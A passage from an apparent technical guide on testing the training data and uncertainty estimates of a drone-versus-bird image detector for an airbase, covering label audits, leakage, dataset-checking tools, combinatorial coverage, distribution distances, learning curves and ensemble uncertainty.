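Random label errors partly cancel out over many images, which supports some engineers' argument that label errors matter less for large models trained on large datasets. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier research that found neural networks naturally robust to random errors. Their own results are less reassuring about systematic errors. They scored 34 models on only those ImageNet images whose original label was wrong and whose correct label was clear. The model that agreed most with the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected labels, and the model that agreed least ranked first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. Over the whole test set, however, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

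More recent evidence comes from overhead imagery. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models, already trained on large image collections, using labels that were deliberately shifted, coarse, loosely outlined or incomplete. They then scored the models against clean labels. In the main comparison, the damaged labels overlapped with the clean ones by about 70%. Averaged over five models and the four kinds of damage, scores fell by between 2.3 and 15.4 points out of 100 across nine datasets. Large models built for satellite data did not consistently lose less than ResNet-50, an older and smaller network. For building outlines, missing labels lowered scores the most.

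The study also tested whether it is better to train on a clean quarter of the data or on all of it with errors. On images of burned land, training on the clean quarter scored 14.4 points higher when the labels were badly damaged, but lower when the damage was mild. On French aerial photographs with badly damaged labels, neither approach was clearly better. These models map areas of land rather than detect drones, so the exact figures won't transfer to the airbase. The results do suggest that a developer with 3% of labels wrong at random should keep all the images and spend its relabelling budget on conditions where errors cluster, such as dusk. The test labels need to be clean whatever the size of the model, because errors in them distort the measurement of its performance.

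### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the test score is too high. This can easily happen by accident with video. Suppose the 50,000 images come from 200 flights and bird sightings, with 250 frames each. If the developer picks 10,000 images at random for testing, nearly every flight or sighting will have about 200 frames in the training data and 50 in the test data. The model can then recognise a particular cloud or hangar roof and recall the label that goes with it. The developer can avoid this by putting all the frames from 160 flights or sightings into training and all the frames from the other 40 into testing. The test set still has 10,000 images but only 40 independent cases, and this kind of leakage no longer inflates the score.

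Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured leakage in a dataset of drone radio signals containing four recordings of each of two drone types. When short segments of the same recording were in both the training and test data, a program for telling the types apart scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Shulman held out whole recordings for testing, it scored 0.46, which is no better than guessing. With only eight recordings, the size of the drop is uncertain. Shulman gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the lower score, but calculates it as if segments were independent, which contradicts the paper's own argument.

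Some drone researchers already keep all frames from a video in the same set. *Drone-PUR* (2026), a collection of images taken from drones, combines eight earlier datasets with new images, and no video supplies frames to both its training and test sets. However, splitting by video is not always enough. Laroca and colleagues also assigned whole videos, but swapped some between training and validation after seeing how the model performed. They wanted a varied validation set and described the swaps openly, but a score on videos chosen this way is no longer independent evidence. Testers should fix the split before anyone sees a result.

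Testers should also search for copies across the training and test sets, since one flight may be recorded under two numbers. If 30% of the test images are near-copies of training images, and the detector gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the rest, it will score about 86% even though its accuracy on new images is 80%.

### What DataEval computes

DataEval is a free, open-source program for checking image datasets. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the work, according to DataEval (2026), the documentation for version 1.1.0. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists it among the tools of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the Pentagon's set of AI testing software. Its cleaning functions run on an ordinary processor, according to OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial*.

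Several of the checks use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes from images so that similar images have similar numbers. The computations and default settings below come from DataEval's *Data Integrity*, and the last column applies them to the airbase.

| Check | What it computes | What it could miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | A short code from each image's raw data; identical images have identical codes | A copy that someone has cropped or compressed again |
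| Near duplicates | A code for the broad pattern of light and dark; similar codes count as a match | It may match two frames of the same sky when only one contains a tiny drone |
| Outliers by statistics | Brightness, contrast, sharpness, size and similar values; one option flags values over 3 standard deviations from the mean | A normal-looking picture of the wrong subject |
| Outliers by embedding | Distance from the nearest group of similar images; flags those over 2.5 standard deviations beyond that group's average | Anything the embedding model does not distinguish |
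| Label errors | Average distance to the 50 nearest images with the same label, divided by that to the 50 nearest with another label; flags ratios of 1 or more | A whole flight with the same wrong label |
| Label counts | Labels per class and per image, and images with no labels | A second drone in an image where someone labelled only the first |

The label check misses a flight whose frames all have the same wrong label, because each frame's 50 nearest neighbours are other frames of that flight. The ratio is therefore low and the labels look right. Running the check on one frame per flight avoids the problem.

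Someone should look at an image flagged as an outlier before deleting it because, as DataEval warns, a statistical test cannot distinguish a rare but important case from a broken sensor frame. In a dataset of mostly summer images, for example, the few with snow would probably be outliers. The OpenTeams tutorial removes bounding boxes with unusual statistics, and in the drone data these could be the smallest boxes, which mark the most distant drones.

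### Signs of tampering

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model learn a fault. A data audit can detect the cruder forms. Warning signs include images with no traceable source, files that have changed since delivery, and wrong labels that cluster in one class or come from one labeller. To detect changed files, the developer and the testers can each compute a cryptographic hash of every file and compare the results. A cryptographic hash is a code, computed from a file's contents, that is practically impossible to forge. The hash DataEval uses to find exact duplicates is not cryptographic, so testers cannot rely on it to detect deliberate changes.

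A careful attacker could avoid most of these signs by altering only a few images and leaving their labels and statistics looking normal. If 50 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, a random audit of 400 would miss all of them about two times in three, and an expert might not notice a poisoned image even if the audit included one. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. Better protection comes from controlling who can change the images between collection and training, and from testing the finished model on data the attacker could not reach.

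### Recording the result

The record should state the dataset version, how the testers drew each sample, who checked it, the tool settings, and every image they removed or relabelled. For the label audit, an entry might read: "Version 3. 400 images drawn at random from 160 flights and sightings; two experts, original labels hidden. 12 labels wrong (3%; 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%), of which 9 were distant drones labelled as birds. Dusk images not yet sampled separately." The last two sentences help the developer most, who can relabel the distant drones first. If the developer adds images, the testers need to repeat the outlier checks on the old images too, because DataEval compares each image with the rest of the dataset.

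Safety reviewers can use the same record. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, proposed including measurements of training data in the evidence given to the Navy's weapon safety review board. Nagy argued that tests of a model's outputs don't reveal what its training data contain. The official who accepts the drone images for a stated use also needs to know what the data contain. Using the entry above, that official could accept the images for daytime training now and wait to accept them for dusk until the testers have checked the dusk labels.

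## Checking whether the data cover the operating conditions

A dataset with few errors can still contain no examples of some kinds of flight. After their audit, the drone detector's testers know that about 3% of the labels are wrong, but they don't know whether the 50,000 images include any fixed-wing drones at dusk. To find out, they need to list the conditions that matter and count the combinations of them that appear in the data.

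### From the mission to a list of factors

The mission is to warn the guards of small drones near the airbase at any hour and in any season. The testers ask what could change the camera's picture of a drone, and each answer becomes a factor. For the drone images, the example's five factors might have these invented levels:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
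| Background | Open sky, trees, buildings, hillside | 4 |
| Range | Under 500 m, 500 to 1,000 m, 1,000 to 1,500 m | 3 |
| Drone type | Small four-rotor, large four-rotor, six-rotor, single-rotor, fixed-wing | 5 |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow | 3 |

These levels give 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations. The bird images need their own list, with species or flock size in place of drone type.

Levels should be defined precisely enough that two people would assign an image to the same one, for example by replacing "dusk" with a range of light-meter readings. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of conversion as part of a procedure for aviation software. The procedure also merges related factors where this hides no dangerous difference, removes combinations that cannot occur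 or do not affect safety, and sets the width of the levels according to how critical each factor is. At the airbase, if no building stood more than 900 metres away, a drone at 1,000 metres or more could not appear in front of one. The testers would then remove the combination "buildings, 1,000 to 1,500 m", because otherwise no dataset could be complete. In a case study of aircraft collision avoidance, the procedure removed roughly 60% of the combinations. It works only for factors with a natural order, such as light or range, so drone type would need separate treatment.

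Experts have to choose the factors because a dataset cannot reveal a condition that nobody recorded. The guards know where the low sun blinds the camera, and intelligence analysts know which drones an opponent flies. Lanus and Freeman (2025) warn in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the later figures are misleading if the experts leave out an important factor or include an irrelevant one.

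Engineers can check the experts' list by experiment. In the method Lanus and Freeman describe, engineers train a new model on data that lack one combination of conditions, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. They compare the model's results on test images with and without that combination, and repeat this for the other combinations. For satellite images of aircraft, the resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither.

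The evidence for an effect of season is weak. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a set of slides, reports a p-value of 0.038 for season, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if season had no effect. But with five factors and two measures, there were ten such tests. If the tests were independent and no factor had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 40%. The results also don't justify dropping viewing angle from testers' own lists of factors. The Air Force's program did badly when its images came from overhead instead of an oblique angle, although other things changed too.

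### Counting the pairs

Accidents can happen when several conditions combine. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. They also point out that tests can run every part of a program's code without showing how the program responds to rare inputs. Testers therefore have to examine combinations of inputs, but they cannot fly all 540 of them.

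Combinatorial coverage measures smaller combinations. It is the share of all possible combinations of *t* levels, each from a different factor, that appear in a dataset *D*:

CCₜ(D) = (t-way combinations in D) / (possible t-way combinations)

With *t* = 2, the combinations are pairs, such as "dusk, fixed-wing". The method comes from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports that interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures. That finding concerns conventional software, and learned models may also fail on combinations of three or four conditions.

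The five factors form ten pairs. Multiplying the numbers of levels in each pair and adding the products gives 12 + 9 + 15 + 9 + 12 + 20 + 12 + 15 + 9 + 15 = 128 pairs of levels. Adding two more factors with four levels each would increase the number of full combinations from 540 to 8,640, but the number of pairs of levels only to 288. Flights in as few as 20 well-chosen combinations can include all 128 pairs of levels.

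Suppose 112 of the 128 pairs appear in the drone images, so that pairwise coverage is 87.5%. That sounds high until the testers list the 16 missing pairs:

| Level | Missing in combination with | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Dusk, night; trees, hillside; 1,000 to 1,500 m; every drone type except the small four-rotor | 9 |
| Fixed-wing drone | Dusk, night; trees, buildings, hillside; 500 to 1,000 m, 1,000 to 1,500 m (and snow, counted above) | 7 |

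Every missing pair involves snow or fixed-wing drones. The data contain only 6 of the 15 pairs with snow and 5 of the 13 with fixed-wing drones, but all 101 of the others. Although only about an eighth of the pairs are missing, 246 of the 540 full combinations (46%) include at least one of them.

The percentage also gives every gap the same weight. Lanus and Freeman illustrate the calculation with a toy dataset of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, which contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values for three yes-or-no features, or 83%. One missing pair is an animal with hair that does not bear live young, which describes hardly any animals besides the platypus. The other is a sea animal that does not bear live young, which describes most fish. Both gaps lower the coverage figure by the same amount, although the second leaves out far more animals.

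For each missing pair, the testers should decide whether to ask for more flights, restrict the detector's use, or accept the gap and record why. If the base has snow for two months a year, the nine pairs with snow need flights or a restriction.

The label should also be one of the factors. The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but learned to detect snow, because its training data lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image can show that the model relies on snow, but the missing pairs of label and background are the reason it does. The equivalent gap in the drone data would be a lack of birds against open sky.

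### Comparing the training data with data from use

Testers may have two datasets and no complete list of possible combinations. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this case, the set difference. It gives the share of combinations in a target dataset *T* that do not appear in a source dataset *S*:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = (t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (t-way combinations in T)

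If footage from a winter trial at the airbase contains 60 pairs, and 9 of them do not appear in the training images, the set difference is 9/60, or 15%. Testers can also use these measures for the two adequacy criteria in the Department of Defense's manual. They can assess sufficiency by the coverage of the test data, and diversity by the set difference between the test and training data.

In an early experiment with aerial images of planes in California, a model trained on images from the south did worse on images from the north, but a model trained on northern images did not do worse on southern ones. The coverage figures in the slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman fit this result. The northern images contained 98% of the pairs in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of the pairs in the northern ones. But this is a single comparison between two regions, so the figures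 had an even chance of matching the result by luck.

In a larger experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images at each angle. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar images together. They then separated the test images whose pairs of factor values all appeared in the training data from those with at least one new pair.

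| Rotation | Images with no new pair | Accuracy | Images with a new pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair, so the measure can identify risky images. But the network also did badly on most images without one. At 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images had no new pair, and the network got only 21% of those right. None of the four factors recorded the rotation directly.

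The comparison between angles is less encouraging. As accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90 degrees, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. The opposite measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily from 4% to 28%. Testers looking for gaps in training data would use the first measure, which changed little. Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no link between coverage and errors. The results support a link within each angle, but in early trials even the link across angles disappeared without the map factor.

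The evidence on how to fill the gaps is mixed. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few target images chosen by set difference improved a model more than adding the same number at random. In the digit experiment, however, further training only on images with new pairs did not improve the model, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample lowered accuracy. Sampling more widely from the regions of the map where such images occurred worked better. A developer whose data lack fixed-wing drones at dusk should therefore collect flights of fixed-wing drones in several kinds of light, including dusk.

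### Why one image per pair is not enough

Coverage counts a pair as present even if only one image contains it. That is reasonable for conventional software, where a single test can expose a fault that always occurs with a given combination. But Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a learned model changes through repeated examples, so one image may have no effect on it.

Even 250 images of "dusk, hillside" may all come from one flight, and so show only one drone and one sunset. The testers should count flights rather than images and set a minimum, say ten per pair. If 30 of the 112 pairs in the drone data each come from fewer than ten flights, only 82 pairs qualify and coverage falls from 87.5% to 64%. Pairs can have enough flights while a dangerous combination of three conditions has none. For the most serious threats, such as a fixed-wing drone against trees at dusk, the testers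 should check whether the data include the full combination.

DataEval, the open-source checking program, has a method that needs no list of factors. It compares image embeddings to find images with few similar neighbours. An earlier version looked for 20 neighbours by default, and its documentation cites a recommended minimum of 20 to 50. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* recommends the method for large datasets in which a few labels or styles are rare. By default, however, that version flagged the most isolated 1% of images, or 500 in a dataset of 50,000, regardless of the dataset's quality. The list is useful for choosing images to inspect, but it cannot show whether coverage is adequate. The method also cannot detect a condition that has no images at all.

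Stefani and colleagues call coverage a structural prerequisite for correct behaviour, but not a guarantee of it. For example, a detector may spot the drone in a test flight in snow at dusk even though it would miss most other drones in those conditions.

### Measuring the distance between two datasets

Pairs depend on what people chose to record. Distance measures compare the images themselves, or numbers computed from them, so they can detect differences that nobody recorded, such as a new camera lens.

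The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a function that scores the similarity of any two images, from 0 for very different to 1 for identical. It compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = S(training, training) + S(airbase, airbase) − 2 × S(training, airbase)

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. It would be close to zero for two datasets of the same kind. To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, testers pool the flights, split them at random into two groups many times, and see how often the result is at least 0.12. The measure works only if the similarity function responds to the differences that matter. If the function scores nearly all images as similar, the result will be small whatever the images show.

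Testers can also train a classifier to tell training images from airbase images, using equal numbers of each and holding back some flights to test it. If it is right about 50% of the time, it has found no difference, though a better classifier or more data might reveal one. If it is right 80% of the time, the datasets differ, and testers can look at the images it classifies most confidently to see how. The difference may be harmless, such as a time stamp in the corner of the picture.

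The Fréchet distance compares the embeddings that a trained model computes from the images. It summarises each dataset by the average embedding (μ) and by a table of how the numbers vary together (Σ):

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two datasets with the same averages and the same variation have a distance of zero even if they differ in other ways, for example if one contains two separate clusters and the other a single broad one. The distance also misses differences that the model's embeddings don't capture. Embeddings from a model trained on ordinary photographs may barely reflect the presence of a drone six pixels wide.

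A small distance between the training images and the airbase images does not prove that a detector will work as well at the airbase as it did in development. Suppose 1% of the airbase images show a drone type that the training data lack and the rest match perfectly. Even an ideal classifier would correctly tell airbase images from training images only 50.5% of the time, and the testers would need nearly 40,000 independent images to distinguish that from guessing. Yet the detector might miss every drone of that type. The distance is also calculated without the labels. If an opponent disguised drones as gulls, the images could look the same as before while the right answer changed from "bird" to "drone".

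A detector may still work well on images that are a large distance from the training data, such as those taken with a new lens. These distances are most useful for deciding which images to label first. Testers can then measure the detector's errors on the labelled images directly.

### Estimating how much more data would help

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training set grows. Engineers often find that it follows a power law:

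error(n) = a × n⁻ᵇ + c

Here *n* is the amount of training data, *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and *a* and *b* set the size and speed of the improvement. To fit the curve, the developer trains the detector on portions of the data and tests each version on the same held-out flights.

Suppose the detector misses 20% of drones after training on 40 flights and sightings, 16% after 80, and 13% after 160. The first doubling cut the miss rate by 4 points and the second by 3, which is three-quarters as much. Under a power law, each further doubling brings three-quarters of the previous gain. The next would cut 2.25 points, giving 10.75% at 320. All the gains after 160 would add up to 9 points, which would lower the miss rate from 13% to 4%, so *c* is 4%. The curve reaches the required 10% at about 425 flights and sightings, 265 more than the developer has.

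Small measurement errors can change this estimate greatly. If the last miss rate had been 13.5% instead of 13%, the calculation would put *c* at 9.3% and the requirement at about 2,400 flights and sightings. With only 40 flights and sightings in the test set, one missed drone moves the miss rate by at least 2.5 points, so the testers could not tell 13% from 13.5%. They should use a larger test set, train several versions at each size, and give the estimate as a range. The estimate is also far more reliable one doubling ahead than four doublings ahead.

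The curve's forecast also depends on the new data being like the old. Another 265 summer flights might bring the miss rate down to 10% in summer and leave it at 50% in snow. If a tenth of all approaches happened in snow, misses there would account for 5 percentage points of the overall miss rate. The developer should draw a separate curve for each important condition and, before ordering hundreds of flights, add a few in snow to see how quickly the snow curve falls.

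Some changes in operating conditions affect performance less than testers might expect. *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, from IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, compared aircraft detection in satellite images of new locations with detection at locations already in the training data. A familiar location helped only slightly for most types of aircraft, but it helped considerably for some, such as China's H-6 bomber.

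In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that an uneven spread of combinations in the data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. The study used one public dataset and several older kinds of learned model.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

If the base cannot wait for winter, the developer might add computer-generated snow to summer images or produce whole scenes in a simulator. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that a model trained on synthetic data will work in real operations only if those data share the relevant correlations with real data. Developers and operators usually don't know in advance which correlations the model will rely on. For example, a simulator might draw the edges of drones slightly sharper than those of birds. The detector could learn that difference and score well on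 simulated images, then fail on real ones.

The guidebook suggests comparing the real and synthetic images by running principal components analysis on each set separately. This method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If the real images vary mainly in overall brightness and cloud, but the synthetic images vary mainly in brightness and the position of the horizon, the simulator may be producing the wrong kind of variety.

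A very different result points to a flaw, but a similar one is only weak evidence that there is none, because the main components describe whatever varies most. In a picture of the sky, that is the light and the clouds, not a drone of a few pixels. The testers can repeat the analysis on small crops around each drone, so that the drone fills more of each image. The method can still miss complicated differences, because it detects only those along straight lines in the data. The guidebook also recommends watching for a growing gap between performance on real and synthetic inputs during training, and checking whether the same features influence the model in both.

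The most direct check is to train one version of the detector with the synthetic images and one without, then test both on real flights. In a hypothetical example, the version trained without synthetic snow detects 55% of drones on real flights in snow and the version trained with it detects 75%, so the synthetic images helped. If the second version also detects 95% of drones in synthetic snow, the simulated scenes are easier than real ones, and the testers should not use the 95% to predict performance in winter.

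Synthetic images can also make coverage look complete, because a developer could quickly generate one for each of the 16 missing pairs and report 100%. The testers should therefore report coverage both with and without synthetic images, such as "87.5% from real flights, 100% including simulation".

### Frequent conditions and dangerous ones

A dataset can rarely both match how often each condition occurs and contain enough examples of the rare and dangerous ones. If 2% of approaches happen in snow, a representative set of 200 approaches contains about four, too few to train or test on. Stefani and colleagues require every relevant combination of conditions to appear, however unlikely, because European aviation guidance demands completeness. They contrast this with software testers who choose inputs according to how often they expect them in use.

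For testing, weighting resolves much of the conflict. The testers fly the same number of approaches in each condition, then weight the results by how often the condition occurs. Suppose they fly 100 approaches at each light level:

| Light | Detected | Share of approaches in a typical year | Share if opponents prefer dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Dusk | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Night | 85% | 20% | 25% |
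| Weighted detection rate | | 91.5% | 85% |

According to the 300 flights, the detector meets the 90% requirement in a typical year, but an opponent who discovered its weakness at dusk could push its detection rate well below that. Balancing the flights across light levels reduces precision only slightly. The margin of error on the 91.5% is about 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 for 300 approaches drawn at random from a typical year, which would have included only about 30 at dusk. Since nobody can be sure of an opponent's habits, the testers should report the rate for each light level as well as the weighted figure.

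Developers can also weight the training images so that errors on some count for more. A condition's usual weight is its share of operational use divided by its share of the training data. If dusk accounts for 20% of approaches but 5% of the images, each dusk image gets a weight of 4. Weighting cannot help with a condition that has no images, and if all the dusk images come from ten flights, any peculiarity of those flights, such as a distinctive cloud, also counts four times as much.

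Too many examples of a class can also do harm. The guidebook calls it "giraffing" when a model reports objects that aren't there, such as giraffes, because its training data contained too many of them. If half the training images show drones but only one in a hundred sightings at the airbase is a drone, the detector may raise too many alarms. A smudge that looks equally like a drone and a bird should score 0.5 in the balanced data but only about 0.01 at the base. Engineers can correct the scores if they know both ratios, so the developer should record how far the mix of training images differs from the mix expected in use.

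## Getting an uncertainty figure from the model

The guards need an output uncertainty for each of the drone detector's alarms to judge which ones to doubt. Coverage checks don't provide this, since they only show which conditions the training images lack. Developers have six common ways to produce an output uncertainty, which differ in how much computing they need and in whether testers can add them to a finished model.

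Computing time matters because the detector operates on a small computer at the airfield. In the invented example, one run (one pass of an image through the model) takes 40 milliseconds on that computer. The camera delivers ten images a second, which leaves time for two runs per image. A method that needs five runs could process only every second image, and one that needs 20 runs only every eighth. Testers who work through stored images on a larger computer do not have this limit.

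### Methods for a finished model

The cheapest figure is the confidence score that the model already produces. Most classifiers compute it with the softmax function, which turns the raw score *z* for each permitted answer into a probability:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Testers need only the model's outputs to use the softmax score. For example, raw scores of 3.2 for "drone" and 1.0 for "bird" give a softmax score of 0.90 for "drone". The softmax score depends only on the gap between the raw scores, and a gap of 4.4 instead of 2.2 gives 0.99. In many networks the gap can keep growing as images become less like the training data, so an unfamiliar object can get a higher softmax score than an ordinary drone.

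Monte Carlo dropout produces several different outputs from one model. Many developers use dropout during training, switching off a random share of the model's internal units at each step so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off when training ends. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same image through the model many times with different units off, and taking the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. For its image tests, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used 20 runs with a fifth of the units off.

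Testers need a version of the model that still contains its dropout layers, which software for small computers often removes. In their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, because all the runs use small variations on one solution. Using dropout only in the last layer reduces the computation to little more than that of one run, but keeps only part of the benefit.

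A Laplace approximation of the last layer estimates how precisely the training data determine that layer's parameters. Engineers measure how quickly the training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If a parameter can move far without raising the error, the data do not determine it precisely. The method represents this uncertainty as a bell curve around the trained values and averages the model's predictions over the curve, which pulls scores with little support in the training data towards 0.5. MacKay developed the underlying Bayesian approach for neural networks in 1992, and Daxberger and colleagues made it practical for large trained models in 2021.

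This method adds little computation to each run and needs no retraining, but it does need the model's parameters and training data, which the example contract provides. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), Daxberger's group found that the method's confidence scores were about as accurate as those of methods that need much more computation. But it treats everything before the last layer as certain, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate it low for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

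### Methods that change the training

To build a deep ensemble, a method Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, the developer trains several copies of the model from different random starting values and averages their outputs. The copies, called members, reach different solutions that fit the training images about equally well, so their outputs tend to diverge on images for which the training data did not determine the answer. Ensembles commonly have five members, which need five times as much memory as a single model and five times as much computation to train and run.

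To save computing resources, some ensembles share most of their parameters between members. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, are nearly identical and behave like a single model. If a supplier offers an ensemble that needs no more computing resources than one model, testers should check how much its members' outputs differ on unfamiliar images.

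Testers who have the training images and settings can also train four extra versions of the model themselves. The spread of their outputs would show the conditions in which the training data do not determine the model's answer, even if the airfield computer runs only the delivered version. This would help the testers choose test flights, but they would still have to measure the delivered version's errors.

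Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, output an amount of "evidence" for each answer instead of a probability. With two answers, the calculation is:

probability = (evidence for the answer + 1) / (total evidence + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (total evidence + 2)

Evidence of 18 for "drone" and 0 for "bird" gives a probability of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.10. Evidence of 50 for each answer, as might come from a familiar but ambiguous smudge, gives a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of only 0.02. With no evidence at all, the probability is again 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1. One run of the network is enough to tell these cases apart, if the evidence figures really measure evidence. However, the network computes these figures rather than counting training images, and *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 result that networks with different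 epistemic uncertainties can reach the same training score.

Distance-aware networks measure how far an image lies from the training data. During training, the developer limits how much each layer can enlarge or shrink the differences between images, so that an unusual image stays far from the others in the model's embeddings. SNGP, by Liu and colleagues, then uses a last layer whose uncertainty grows with that distance. DDU, by Mukhoti and colleagues, measures the density of training images around the new one. Both need only about one run of the model per image. A related measure, the Mahalanobis distance, works on a finished model if testers can read its embeddings.

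### Which methods hold up in comparisons

The extra methods add little when choosing which familiar images to refer to a person. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet by discarding the most uncertain outputs and scoring the rest, and found that an ordinary single model was highly competitive. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found similar results on ImageNet, where most of the methods tested scored within 0.014 of an ordinary model, on a scale from 0 to 1, at predicting which outputs were wrong.

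The differences between methods are easier to see on unfamiliar images. When Hofman and colleagues mixed in textures and nature photographs from outside the training data, deep ensembles clearly beat the single model. Evidential networks were among the worst, and they also did consistently worse than the single model on familiar images. In the earlier benchmark, evidential networks predicted their own errors better than the other methods did, but they made more errors, and the advantage disappeared among models of similar accuracy.

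Deep ensembles also did best in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), which tested 19 combinations of methods for outlining objects in images. The work closest to the airbase is a drone-detection project at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty mainly with ensembles and found that their model was less likely to be right when uncertainty was high. They call the result preliminary and give no figures. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute part of the ensembles' general advantage to their use of more computing power, and say the advantage narrows once engineers correct each member's confidence scores.

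The evidence on distance-aware networks conflicts. Gillis and Trappenberg give DDU their highest rating for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it came last when Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well methods distinguish normal photographs from mildly corrupted ones, scoring 0.675 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The kind of test may explain the difference, because Gillis and Trappenberg's rating rests largely on pictures of different subjects, not damaged pictures of familiar ones. A method that detects unfamiliar objects may therefore fail to detect rain on the lens. The Mahalanobis distance came first in the same test, but it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues had trained on corruptions of that exact strength, and its lead vanished at the next strength up.

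Rankings also depend on the data. On nine of 13 tasks, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the rankings on ImageNet differed substantially from those on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. The airbase's testers should therefore compare two or three candidates on their own labelled flights, including some in conditions missing from the training data.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts

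A single uncertainty figure does not show whether more training data would help. The usual way to find out is to split the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit at 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. For an ensemble, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. Two images can have the same total for different reasons:

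| Members' scores for "drone" | Average score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.26 bit | 0.74 bit |

In the second row, a score of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bit and a score of 0.5 has 1 bit, so the average is (4 × 0.08 + 1) / 5 = 0.26 bit. The remaining 0.74 bit comes from the differences between members.

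The guards should treat both alarms as unresolved, since 0.5 favours neither answer, but the testers should respond to each differently. If every member gives 0.5, the picture is probably ambiguous, so the testers could recommend a better lens or a second sensor rather than more training images. If the members give confident but opposite answers, the testers should look up the image's light, background and drone type in the coverage table. They can then ask for more flights in those conditions and restrict the detector's use there until it improves. Darling and colleagues do something similar with simulated pictures. They generate more images like the uncertain ones, retrain the model, and measure the uncertainty again.

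### Whether the split can be trusted

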